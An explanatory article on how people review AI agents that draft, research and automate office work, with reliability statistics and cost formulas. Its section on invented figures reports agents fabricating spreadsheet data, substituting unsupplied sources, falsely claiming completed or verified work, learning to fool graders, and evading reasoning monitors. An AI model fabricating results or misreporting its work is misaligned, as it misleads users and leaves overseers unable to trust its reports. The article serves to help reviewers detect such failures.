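# Human review of AI agents in drafting, research and business automation

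## What a reviewed agent workflow is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as files, email or accounting software. Companies use agents to draft documents, research questions, answer customers, handle routine office tasks and prepare accounts. In a reviewed agent workflow, a person checks the agent's work and can change or reject it. This check is necessary because an agent's work often looks finished even when it contains mistakes.

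Official statistics give only a rough idea of how common agents are. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 19.8% in early May 2026. The share rose to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to the table of bureau results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A business answers yes whether it uses a forecasting program or an agent with access to its ledger, so the share that uses agents is probably a good deal lower.

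### One email, from instruction to sending

In an invented example, a supplier writes to a company's accounts department to say that invoice 4471, for $2,380, is thirty days overdue and to ask when it will be paid. A clerk tells an AI agent to reply.

The language model on its own can only produce text. Software called the harness gives it tools, runs its tool calls and sets its limits. The harness passes the model the clerk's instruction, the supplier's email and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it. In this case, the tool is the invoice lookup and the value is the number 4471. The harness runs the lookup in the accounting software and adds the result to the text the model works from. These steps repeat with each new tool call until the model produces a final message or the harness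 stops it.

The lookup returns the invoice record. The invoice is on hold because the warehouse counted 90 units and the supplier billed for 100. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a message from two weeks ago in which a colleague asked the supplier for a corrected invoice. It then checks the payment calendar, writes a reply that explains the hold and names the next payment run after a correction arrives, and saves the reply in the drafts folder. The clerk compares the reply with the invoice record, softens one sentence and sends it.

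Any of these steps can go wrong. The lookup may return a different supplier with a similar name. It may return nothing, and the agent may still write in its reply that the payment left on Friday. That would be a fabrication (content presented as read, found or done with no basis in any source or action). Or the agent may release the hold on the invoice, which would be a side effect (a change the task did not call for).

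Agents do make mistakes of this general kind. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built simulated business systems with 507 tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and requests for access to software. After each attempt, a program compared the records with what the task required and failed the agent for any wrong, missing or extra change. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of the failures came from trouble with tools. In these cases the agent did not recover from an error or a fruitless lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded. In another 10.3% of failures, the agent changed the records but left them wrong, sometimes while telling the user that nothing was wrong.

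### Scope, evidence and a decision

Three safeguards limit the damage: a narrow task, evidence attached to the result, and a person's decision before the result takes effect.

A task's scope is the data an agent may read, the tools it may use and the changes it may make, and a task is narrow when that scope is narrow. To answer the supplier's email, the agent needs to read this supplier's invoices and correspondence and the payment calendar. It also needs permission to save a draft, but not a tool that can release a hold. Harnesses often give agents far more access than one task needs. In the five simulated businesses of Li and colleagues, agents had between 10 and 16 tools that could change records, while the reply to the supplier requires only one such tool.

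Software can enforce a limit on an agent, or a written policy can state the limit and leave the agent to follow it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline, uses both kinds. The payment tool rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, whatever the model writes. The baggage allowance appears only in a policy document, so the agent has to read the policy and apply it correctly. Where a mistake would do serious harm to a company, a limit in the tool or the harness is safer. Draft mode is a limit of this kind, because it lets the agent prepare a message or record but not send or post it.

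Evidence is material attached to a result that lets a reviewer check it without redoing the work, such as a source passage, a comparison of versions or a log. Here that would be the invoice record with its note about the hold, the colleague's earlier message and the date of the payment run, each beside the sentence that relies on it. The clerk can compare them in a couple of minutes. An agent's own summary of what it did is a poor substitute. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list misrepresented tool outputs and reports that conceal failures among the known problems of agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight. It is better for the harness to copy the records and the log directly from the systems involved.

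Even good evidence for the sentences in the draft can't show the clerk what the agent missed, such as a later email from the supplier that it never opened. A log of the agent's searches helps a little, because a clerk who knows the supplier may notice that a search is missing.

The decision is part of review, a person's check of an agent's plan, action or result, with the power to change or reject it. Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. The clerk does both by pressing send. In a larger company, the clerk might check the facts while a manager decides whether to promise a payment date. The course gives the example of a support assistant that creates tickets. If the software creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, the model has in effect made an operational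 decision. The operator makes that decision if the software instead prints the draft ticket and waits for the operator to confirm it.

### Four places for review

A person can step in at the plan, at each consequential action, at the finished result before release, or afterwards on a sample.

Checking the plan takes little time because it is only a few lines long. If the agent proposes to look up invoice 4471, release the hold and tell the supplier that payment is on its way, the clerk can stop it before it acts. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen the records, and it may later do something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

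A consequential action changes something outside the draft, such as making a payment, deleting a file, granting access or sending a message. The harness can pause before each of these actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow that one action. This is the only check of the four that stops a harmful action mid-task. However, it repeatedly interrupts people, and those who see many prompts tend to start approving them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

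The Aalto course recommends, as a good default, that a person review drafted emails and support replies before they are sent. The clerk sees the whole reply with its evidence and can judge it as the supplier will, but may not see how the agent produced it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, and that supervision has to include the work while it is running. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the grading in *τ-bench* has the same weakness. It compares the final database with the correct one, so it can pass an agent that processed a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Reviewers of finished work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

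Checking a sample of an agent's work after it has gone out helps reviewers measure the error rate and find recurring faults, but it is too late to stop the mistakes in that sample. It suits work where a single mistake is easy to correct.

How much review a workflow needs depends heavily on what the agent can change. If it can only save a draft, little needs approval, and the clerk can concentrate on the reply itself. An agent that can also release holds and schedule payments needs approval prompts for both, and the clerk has to read them.

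### Five kinds of work

Aalto University suggests four considerations for deciding how closely a person should supervise a step: how serious the consequences of a wrong answer or action would be, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the task requires domain judgment or accountability, and whether the task affects someone's rights, access, safety or opportunities. The answers vary a good deal between office tasks.

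| Work | Output | Worst likely error | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A revised contract, memo or report | A changed or missing passage that nobody asked the agent to touch | Yes, from the earlier version, until someone signs or relies on the text |
| Research | A memo with cited sources | A source that does not exist or does not support the claim | Yes before publication; afterwards only by a public correction |
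| Support replies | An answer to a customer | A false statement about the customer's rights or the company's policy | No, though the company can correct it and compensate |
| Workflow automation | Changed records, permissions and bookings; sent messages | A change to the wrong record, or access for the wrong person | Often for a record; not for a leaked file or a sent email |
| Account preparation | Ledger entries, reconciliations, reports | An invented figure that makes the books appear to balance | Yes before filing or payment; later with difficulty |

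(Reconciliation means matching two independent records, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and explaining every difference.) In most of these rows, the answer depends on whether the work has left the company or someone has acted on it. Draft mode holds the work back until a person has reviewed it.

### Errors that remain, and when delegation pays

Review catches some errors and misses others. Suppose an agent produces N items, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers find a share c of those errors. The share c is the catch rate. What remains is the residual error:

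N · p · (1 − c)

With 200 replies, an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 70%, the agent writes 10 wrong replies, reviewers catch 7 and the other 3 go out. (All numbers in this part are illustrative.) The formula applies when reviewers fix every error they find and add none. Halving the agent's error rate would reduce the 3 to 1.5, as would raising the catch rate to 85%.

If someone checks a random 20 of the 200 replies afterwards, there is about a 27% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 3 wrong ones.

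Review also takes time, and at some point the clerk would do better to write the email alone. Delegation saves time when

manual time > review time + p · c · (repair time) + p · (1 − c) · (loss from a missed error)

Both sides are averages per item, in minutes. Suppose the email takes 30 minutes by hand and 8 minutes to review, the agent gets one in five wrong (p = 0.2), the clerk catches 80% of the errors (c = 0.8), and a repair takes 15 minutes. Repairs then add 0.2 × 0.8 × 15 = 2.4 minutes per email. The clerk misses errors in 4% of emails. If the loss from a missed error is equivalent to 120 minutes, missed errors add 4.8 minutes per email and the total is 15.2, about half the manual time. If the loss is 600 minutes, say because the company promised a payment that it doesn't owe and spends days getting out of it, they add 24 minutes and the total is 34.4, more than the manual time. The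 total equals the manual time when the loss is 490 minutes.

Without review, every error goes out, and the expected loss per email is p times the loss from a missed error. With the same numbers, review saves time overall when a missed error leads to a loss of more than 65 minutes. That threshold is the repair time of 15 minutes plus 8 ÷ 0.16, the review time divided by the share of emails in which the clerk catches an error. Below it, review takes more time than it saves, which fits the Aalto course's view that a person need not approve every low-risk output.

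The formula assumes that the clerk's own emails contain no errors, which favours doing the work by hand. If the clerk gets 2% of them wrong and each error adds 600 minutes, the average time per email by hand rises from 30 minutes to 42, and delegation saves time again. A company using the formula therefore has to measure its staff's error rate as well as its agent's.

### Whether success repeats

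One test run per task gives a weak estimate of p, because an agent may respond differently to the same request the next time. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An accounts department that runs eight such emails through the agent therefore has about a 57% chance of getting at least one bad draft.

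A tester estimates pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, s. The estimate for one task is C(s, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of those picks that contain only successes. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, it is 28 ÷ 45, or 62%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits program code, because a developer can run automatic tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters a great deal when an agent emails a supplier, because the supplier receives only one attempt. In tests by Li and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but only 10.93% all twenty times.

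The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would complete only about 0.03% of tasks all twenty times. The failures must therefore cluster, with the model handling many tasks correctly nearly every time and getting others wrong repeatedly. The 43% above is likewise a lower limit, because it assumes the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%.

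Failures are much easier for a reviewer to manage when they cluster in difficult tasks. If a company can recognise those tasks in advance, it can assign them to people instead of the agent, whereas random errors require someone to read everything with equal care. A company can find out which pattern it has by running the same tasks repeatedly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability, measured by the average success rate, from reliability, measured by the share of tasks solved on every run.

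Success rates on one kind of work are also a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of attempts at the retail tasks and 49.95% at the travel bookings. Li and colleagues also used invented records and a simulated user who always cooperates, whereas real suppliers sometimes don't. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more test runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious, and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. An accounts department could test an agent on fifty supplier emails that staff have already answered, running it in draft mode several times on each and comparing the drafts with the replies staff sent.

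## Invented figures: agents and people given the same office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agents with people across a wider range of office work. They gave both the same 16 tasks, including matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a quarterly report and designing a company's landing page. The tasks require data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Using US Department of Labor records, the researchers estimate that 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 computer-based occupations involve these five skills.

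For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software they liked, including AI tools. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands (an open-source harness) with GPT-4o, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. There were 112 runs, 48 by people and 64 by agents. A program scored the work at several checkpoints per task, so unfinished work earned credit for its correct parts.

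The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers', but on tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). Those averages include tasks that the agents got wrong and exclude the cost of any review. With Claude Sonnet 4, a company could spend $22.40 per task on checking and repairs before the saving disappeared.

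Most agents carried on to the end of a task even when they had got parts of it wrong. Wang and colleagues observed that agents often put apparent progress ahead of completing each step correctly, and sometimes skipped steps. A reviewer may therefore receive a file that looks finished even though some steps were done wrong or never attempted.

### The scanned bills and the company reports

In one task, an agent had to copy data from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which is trivial for a person. The agent struggled to extract the data from the images, then made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file as its result. Its displayed reasoning didn't mention that it had invented anything.

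The agent did have some ability to read the bills. When the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it viewed the bills one at a time, extracted the data from each and then collected everything in a spreadsheet, this time correctly. This is only one example, but it suggests that a clerk should try giving an agent a more explicit procedure before taking such a task away from it.

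In another task, a user supplied companies' 10-Ks (the annual reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator) and asked for a written report based on them. The agent had trouble getting numbers out of a PDF. It then searched the web for 10-Ks and worked from the ones it found.

Because 10-K reports are public, searching for a public copy may only have wasted time. It could also have led the agent to the wrong year or to a version that the company later amended. A company's internal accounts have no public copy, so anything the agent found would be wrong. Figures taken from the wrong document are harder to notice than made-up bills because the document is real. The agent fabricates if it presents those figures as coming from the files supplied.

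Asking the user for a readable copy would have been better. Manus stopped to check with users 12.5–37.5% more often than the other agents.

### Why agents invent results

Wang and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and rewards the attempts that a grader scores well. If the grader only checks whether an output exists, the model is rewarded for inventing a spreadsheet but not for honestly reporting that it failed.

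A small calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an invented spreadsheet earns 1 point unless the grader detects the invention, which it does with probability d, and an admission of failure earns r points. Inventing earns 1 − d points on average, so it pays whenever

1 − d > r

If an admission earns no points, inventing a figure scores better on average unless the grader catches every invented figure. If the grader catches 60% of them, an admission has to earn more than 0.4 points to be the better choice.

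OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, similarly explains that models can learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, with broken tools or missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. In the terms above, OpenAI raised r. GPT-5 gave far fewer deceptive answers in such situations than o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model. The two models differ in other ways too, so the change in rewards may not explain the whole improvement.

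The wording of an instruction also affects how often an agent deceives. In a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify a log, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found deception in 3.4% of cases when the goal was weakly worded and 21% when it was strongly worded (for example, "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters"). Telling an agent to return a complete table whatever happens may have a similar effect.

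Long tasks seem to add to the problem. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce published physics papers, describes the same sequence in several tasks. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which then crashes, runs too slowly or fails to settle on an answer. The agent then fills the output files with rough approximations, fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of looking for the cause. The researchers think the agent drifts from its original instructions as the task goes on. In one such case, the code contained all the main parts of the required method, but several key results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

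### The agent's own account

An agent's summary rarely shows that the agent made up figures. Wang and colleagues used another model to turn the recordings into lists of steps, and found that the steps often just repeated the user's instruction. One step was "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", but the agent had actually made up five entries and exported them to Excel. A company that has a second model summarise an agent's log could therefore get the same false account from that model as from the agent.

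Asking the agent doesn't settle the matter either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its experiments on cheating that asking a model whether it took prohibited actions is not a reliable way to find out.

The model's written reasoning is sometimes more informative than its answer. When an agent studied in *SCOPE* (2025) could not read the files it needed, its log contained the words "Let's assume the applicant data contains...". The agent then gave a confident, neatly formatted answer based on that assumption, which anyone reading only the answer would have missed.

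But newer models don't always leave such a trace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) examines cases in which a monitoring model read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and missed its deception. Sol had often identified that its tools were unavailable, and in some cases had planned to disclose this. The problem became clear only in the final answer, which could present unverified work as complete. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

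Users often complain that agents falsely report work as completed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about agents' failures, found 679 reports (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. In one, the agent left one of 15 files unchanged but claimed otherwise. Another 213 reports concerned false statements about the state of the user's files or system. These counts include only what users noticed, so they may miss the most convincing inventions.

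### When people hand work over

The freelancers' own use of AI gives some idea of the time all this takes. They used AI tools in 24.5% of their recorded runs. In three quarters of those, they used AI for particular steps, such as getting ideas for a design, which sped up the work by 24.3% compared with people who used no AI. In the rest, they handed the whole task to AI, and the work took 17.7% longer.

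Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the time people spent checking, debugging and correcting the AI's work. They also suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to delegate everything. If so, their lower expertise would explain some of the delay. The slowdown was measured in only about three runs, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Still, the slowdown is consistent with the earlier formula for delegation, in which review and repair can take more time than the agent saves.

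Dividing a task between a person and an agent can work better than giving all of it to either one. Manus failed one data analysis task because it got stuck navigating the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The person also knew which files the agent had received, which makes the result easier to check.

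### Measurements in newer models

The study used models that are now old. OpenAI has repeatedly measured how its models behave when they lack something they need. One test deletes the images from questions about images. In others, every call to the web browser returns an error, or a coding task is impossible. The table gives the share of deceptive responses, such as an answer about an image the model never received.

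| Model | Images deleted | Browser broken | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9.1% | 25.6% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the GPT-5 card of August 2025, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, but the December figures alone show that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 with missing images.

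The required format was part of the reason. The 54% comes from prompts with lenient output requirements. When the prompts were strict, such as demanding only a whole number, GPT-5.2 gave an answer 88.8% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the model had prioritized following the format over declining to answer. The worse coding score is less troubling, because GPT-5.2 tended to try to build the missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

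Meanwhile, OpenAI estimated that the share of deceptive responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. So a model can deceive users less often overall and still get worse at reporting that an attachment is missing. The missing-image test is more relevant to an office that sends its agent scanned bills.

The 2026 results are better, with some exceptions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI had the model write a new final response to past ChatGPT conversations. Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI's staff used Sol for coding and research, it sometimes fabricated research results. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged this, Sol found that the script just assigned the expected answer.

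Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate of seriously objectionable behaviour in OpenAI's internal coding tasks at 0.251%, or about 1 in 400. This isn't a fabrication rate, because it includes actions such as deleting data without approval, and OpenAI usually rates an exaggerated claim of success as less severe.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does considerably better than Sol on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI found that at the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the same rates in normal use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions against deception that its products include. The comparison is therefore good evidence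 that Astra is more honest than Sol, but an accounts department can't use it to estimate how many invented figures to expect.

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also invented figures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several published studies. When it tried to fetch one of them, the tool returned a message saying that the numbers were in image-based tables it could not read, and that it could not fabricate or estimate them. The agent then wrote a script that rebuilt average weight gains from an assumed baseline and fragments of text. It used these to calculate effects with confidence intervals, including one with a p-value of 0.047. The agent labeled the step a "reconstruction", but its main conclusion depended on the invented data. The researchers call such inventions rare.

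The AI team at Oppo, a Chinese phone maker, analyzed about 1,000 automated research reports and attributed nearly 20% of the errors to plausible but fake content, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. One report gave an investment fund an annual return of exactly 30.2% over 20 years, a figure that is not public.

### Checks that expose an invented figure

The most direct check is to trace a few values back to the original documents. The clerk picks an amount in the spreadsheet, opens the bill it supposedly came from and looks for the same amount. Judging whether the amount seems reasonable is a much weaker check, because an invented figure can be close to the truth. In *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, an agent stated that a city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. This was roughly right, but the distance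 was not in the data the agent had been given.

If an agent invented every figure, tracing one is enough to find out. If it invented only some, a small random sample can easily miss them. For N values of which m are invented, the chance that a random sample of k contains at least one invented value is

1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

If 4 of 40 bills are invented, the clerk has a 43% chance of finding at least one by checking 5 at random, and a 70% chance by checking 10. The clerk can improve these odds by starting with the faintest scans, handwritten bills and unusual file types, since agents tend to invent data when they have trouble reading a document.

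Tracing also catches misreadings. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, misread digits were the most common failure for seven of the ten agents. Tracing cannot catch an error in the original document. On the seven tasks where the printed figure was wrong, the agents succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 41% on the other tasks, and in most of the failures they repeated the printed figure. The clerk should therefore also check that the individual amounts add up to the stated total.

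A list of the files the agent opened is also useful, provided it comes from the harness's log. If the user in the 10-K case had compared such a list with the files supplied, the web search and the substitute reports would have been obvious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a procedure that extends this check to everything the agent tells the user. The reviewer collects the agent's claims, then compares them with the log, looking for certainty about things the agent never verified, errors it left out of its summary, and claims of work it did not do.

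But a log entry for an opened file doesn't prove that the agent used the contents. In the receipt example, the agent had viewed all five receipts before it made up the entries. The evidence would be in its script, which contained invented data instead of code to extract the real data. *From FAIR to AWARE* similarly reports that after a failed download, agents filled variables meant for model results with random numbers. The developers now use a program that scans the agents' code for this pattern and stops the run when it finds a match. FabScore, a method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, applies a broader version of this check to AI-written research papers. A coding agent inspects and runs the accompanying code to see whether it produces each reported number.

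Finally, the agent needs a permitted way to report failure. A spreadsheet for scanned bills can include a column for marking a bill "could not read", with the amount left blank. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images much more often when the prompt allowed nothing but an answer, though it still answered more than half of the time under lenient requirements. It is therefore safer to build the rule into the tools. In the system that *From FAIR to AWARE* describes, a tool that cannot reach its source must report a failure that names what is missing, and may not return substitute data.

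A company can test in advance whether its agent will use that option. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that impossible tasks have no valid solution, so any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes several tests that would suit an office, using a file the agent has no tool to read, a file with incomplete or irrelevant contents, or a document that doesn't exist. The accounts department could put one illegible scan among twenty ordinary bills and repeat the test several times. Any amount the agent enters for that scan is invented. If the agent marks the row "could not read", a clerk can ask the supplier for a better copy.

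## Drafting: documents edited over twenty rounds

A clerk can check figures that an agent copied from a bill against the bill itself, but has to check a revised contract or report against the previous version. The mistake may be in a passage that nobody asked the agent to change. Each revision also starts from the one before, so an early error stays in the document until someone notices it.

Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52 in April 2026 to measure this kind of damage. The benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python programming, recipes, music notation and crystallography. Each of its 310 work environments contains a document and usually five to ten editing tasks. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers tested 19 models.

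### A ledger, split and merged

To grade an edited document, a tester normally needs a correct version to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 has more than 2,000 editing tasks, and experts would have had to write a correct version for each. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that a second edit can undo.

In one of the accounting tasks, the model receives a ledger and splits it into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the split, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger. Splitting would normally lose the order of the entries, so tasks of this kind also have the model record it. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original, so anything missing or different counts as damage.

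Each edit counts as one interaction, so a split and a merge make two. The main experiment chains ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and rotates through the document's editing tasks. The model also receives a few related documents it doesn't need, much like those in a real office folder.

The score after k interactions is

RS@k = 100 · sim(original, document after k interactions)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Because the researchers can only compare the documents after a complete round trip, k is always even.

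For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the document into its parts, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients and steps in a recipe, and compares those. Differences such as extra spaces don't affect the result. They tested each program by removing parts of a document. If K of N parts are missing, the similarity must be at most 1 − K/N, so a ledger that has lost 12 of its 120 entries can score no more than 90%.

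The score measures only how well the content survives, so a model that splits a ledger badly can still get full marks if the split is easy to reverse. GPT-5.4 judged a sample of over 12,000 edits and found that 16.7% carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### The scores after 20 interactions

The table shows the three strongest models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

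| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure | Share of the loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |

On average, these models lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content. Older models did far worse. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7.

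The best model reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 in response to discussion of the results, reports that Python was the main success, with an average loss of less than 1%. A separate analysis found that GPT-5.2 preserved repetitive, structured documents better than ordinary prose. So an agent that handles a company's data files well may still damage its reports.

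The researchers also tested four OpenAI models with a basic harness for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code. After 20 interactions, the models scored between 2.7 and 9.1 points lower with these tools than without them, or about 6 points lower on average, even though the harness let them leave irrelevant files unopened. Without tools, they received the full text of every file.

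### Why the first round predicts little

Gemini scored 96.8 after its first round trip. If each later round trip had preserved the same share of the document, the score after ten would have been 100 × 0.968^10, or about 72. The actual score was 80.9. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after its first round trip, and the same calculation gives about 56 after ten, but its actual score was 71.5.

Repetition explains part of the gap, because the relay has ten round trips and most documents have fewer than ten editing tasks. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1 when it repeated one task ten times and at 66.9 when it rotated through several. The researchers concluded that most of the damage comes from the variety of tasks. A company report usually gets different edits in each round, so the lower figure is more relevant to an office.

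A good first round can also be misleading. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on shorter and longer versions of the same documents in five domains. After one round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7 and the 1,000-token versions 97.3. After ten round trips, the longer versions had fallen to 72.3 and the shorter ones to 91.4. A company that tests an agent on one revision of a short memo therefore learns little about the state of a long report after ten revisions.

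Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 points after the tenth. This is a reason to give an agent only the documents the task requires.

### Rare, large and silent errors

Most of the loss came from a few bad rounds, although the average scores suggest gradual wear. About 62% of Gemini's runs had no critical failure. Averaged over all runs, critical failures lowered Gemini's score by 19.2 points, or about 50 points for each run that had one, before any points it regained later. The average of 80.9 therefore describes a typical document poorly, because most documents stayed in fairly good condition and a minority were heavily damaged.

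A reviewer may therefore see many good revisions before a bad one, and be reading less carefully by the time it arrives. How easy it is to notice a loss of 10 points or more depends on the kind of loss. Missing content can be easy to spot, since a document that has lost a third of its entries is visibly shorter. It caused 70–73% of the damage in two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

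Suppose an agent assigns thirty ledger entries to the wrong category, or changes the payment period in a contract from 30 days to 60. The document keeps its length and layout, every sentence makes sense, and no error message appears. Someone who rereads only the new version can judge whether it is plausible but can't see what it used to say.

Asking a second model to compare the versions is also unreliable. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the actual scores. Models used as judges tended to overrate damaged documents because the documents looked so similar to the originals.

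### How far the result applies

Microsoft Research describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warns against treating it as a measure of overall ability. No person checked the document between rounds. Microsoft Research also says its harness does not represent products built for a particular kind of work, and that such products can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialised tools. It gives no figures for how much these checks and tools help.

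A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses with METR's simpler default ones. The companies' harnesses did no better with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The study measured how long a task the models could complete, so it is only indirect evidence about document editing. A harness that compares versions after each edit could still make a large difference.

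The round trips are also artificial, since people don't normally split a ledger and merge it again ten times. The benchmark favours edits that transform a document, and GPT-5.2 did worse on tasks that reorganised the whole text than on local changes, so correcting a date in a clause is probably much safer. On the other hand, the documents were short and the instructions precise, whereas colleagues often send an agent a long file and a vague request. The benchmark is good evidence that damage can accumulate unnoticed, but a company can't use the scores to estimate its own error rate.

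The newest model in DELEGATE-52 dates from March 2026. For later models, the closest evidence comes from *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight agents 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart and then labelling it. The agents worked in full harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. A program checked the requested change and whether certain other features of the document, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs, had stayed the same.

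Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people. The next best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 66.7%. All eight agents did worse when a task combined several edits, though Opus 5 dropped by only about 3 points.

Opus 5 rarely changed the wrong thing. Of its 83 failures, 24 delivered no document, and most of the other 59 had a wrong setting or a fault in the document's structure. By the percentages that Park and colleagues give, only four were changes in the wrong place and one was a change nobody had requested, together 0.8% of all tasks. This is much more encouraging than the DELEGATE-52 results, but the documents contained little besides what each task needed, so there was less to damage. Each task also started from a fresh file, so errors could not carry over from one task to the next. If each edit had an independent 0.8% chance of such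 an error, about one document in seven would contain at least one after twenty edits.

### Compare the draft with the original

The most useful precaution is to keep the original where the agent cannot change it. After each edit, the harness can then compare the two versions by finding the text they share and marking everything else, which shows exactly what the agent added and removed. If the clerk asked for a change to clause 3 and clause 14 is also marked, something has gone wrong, and the clerk can see this without knowing the contract well.

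Comparing the two saved files is more reliable than using Word's tracked changes, which show only the changes made while tracking was on.

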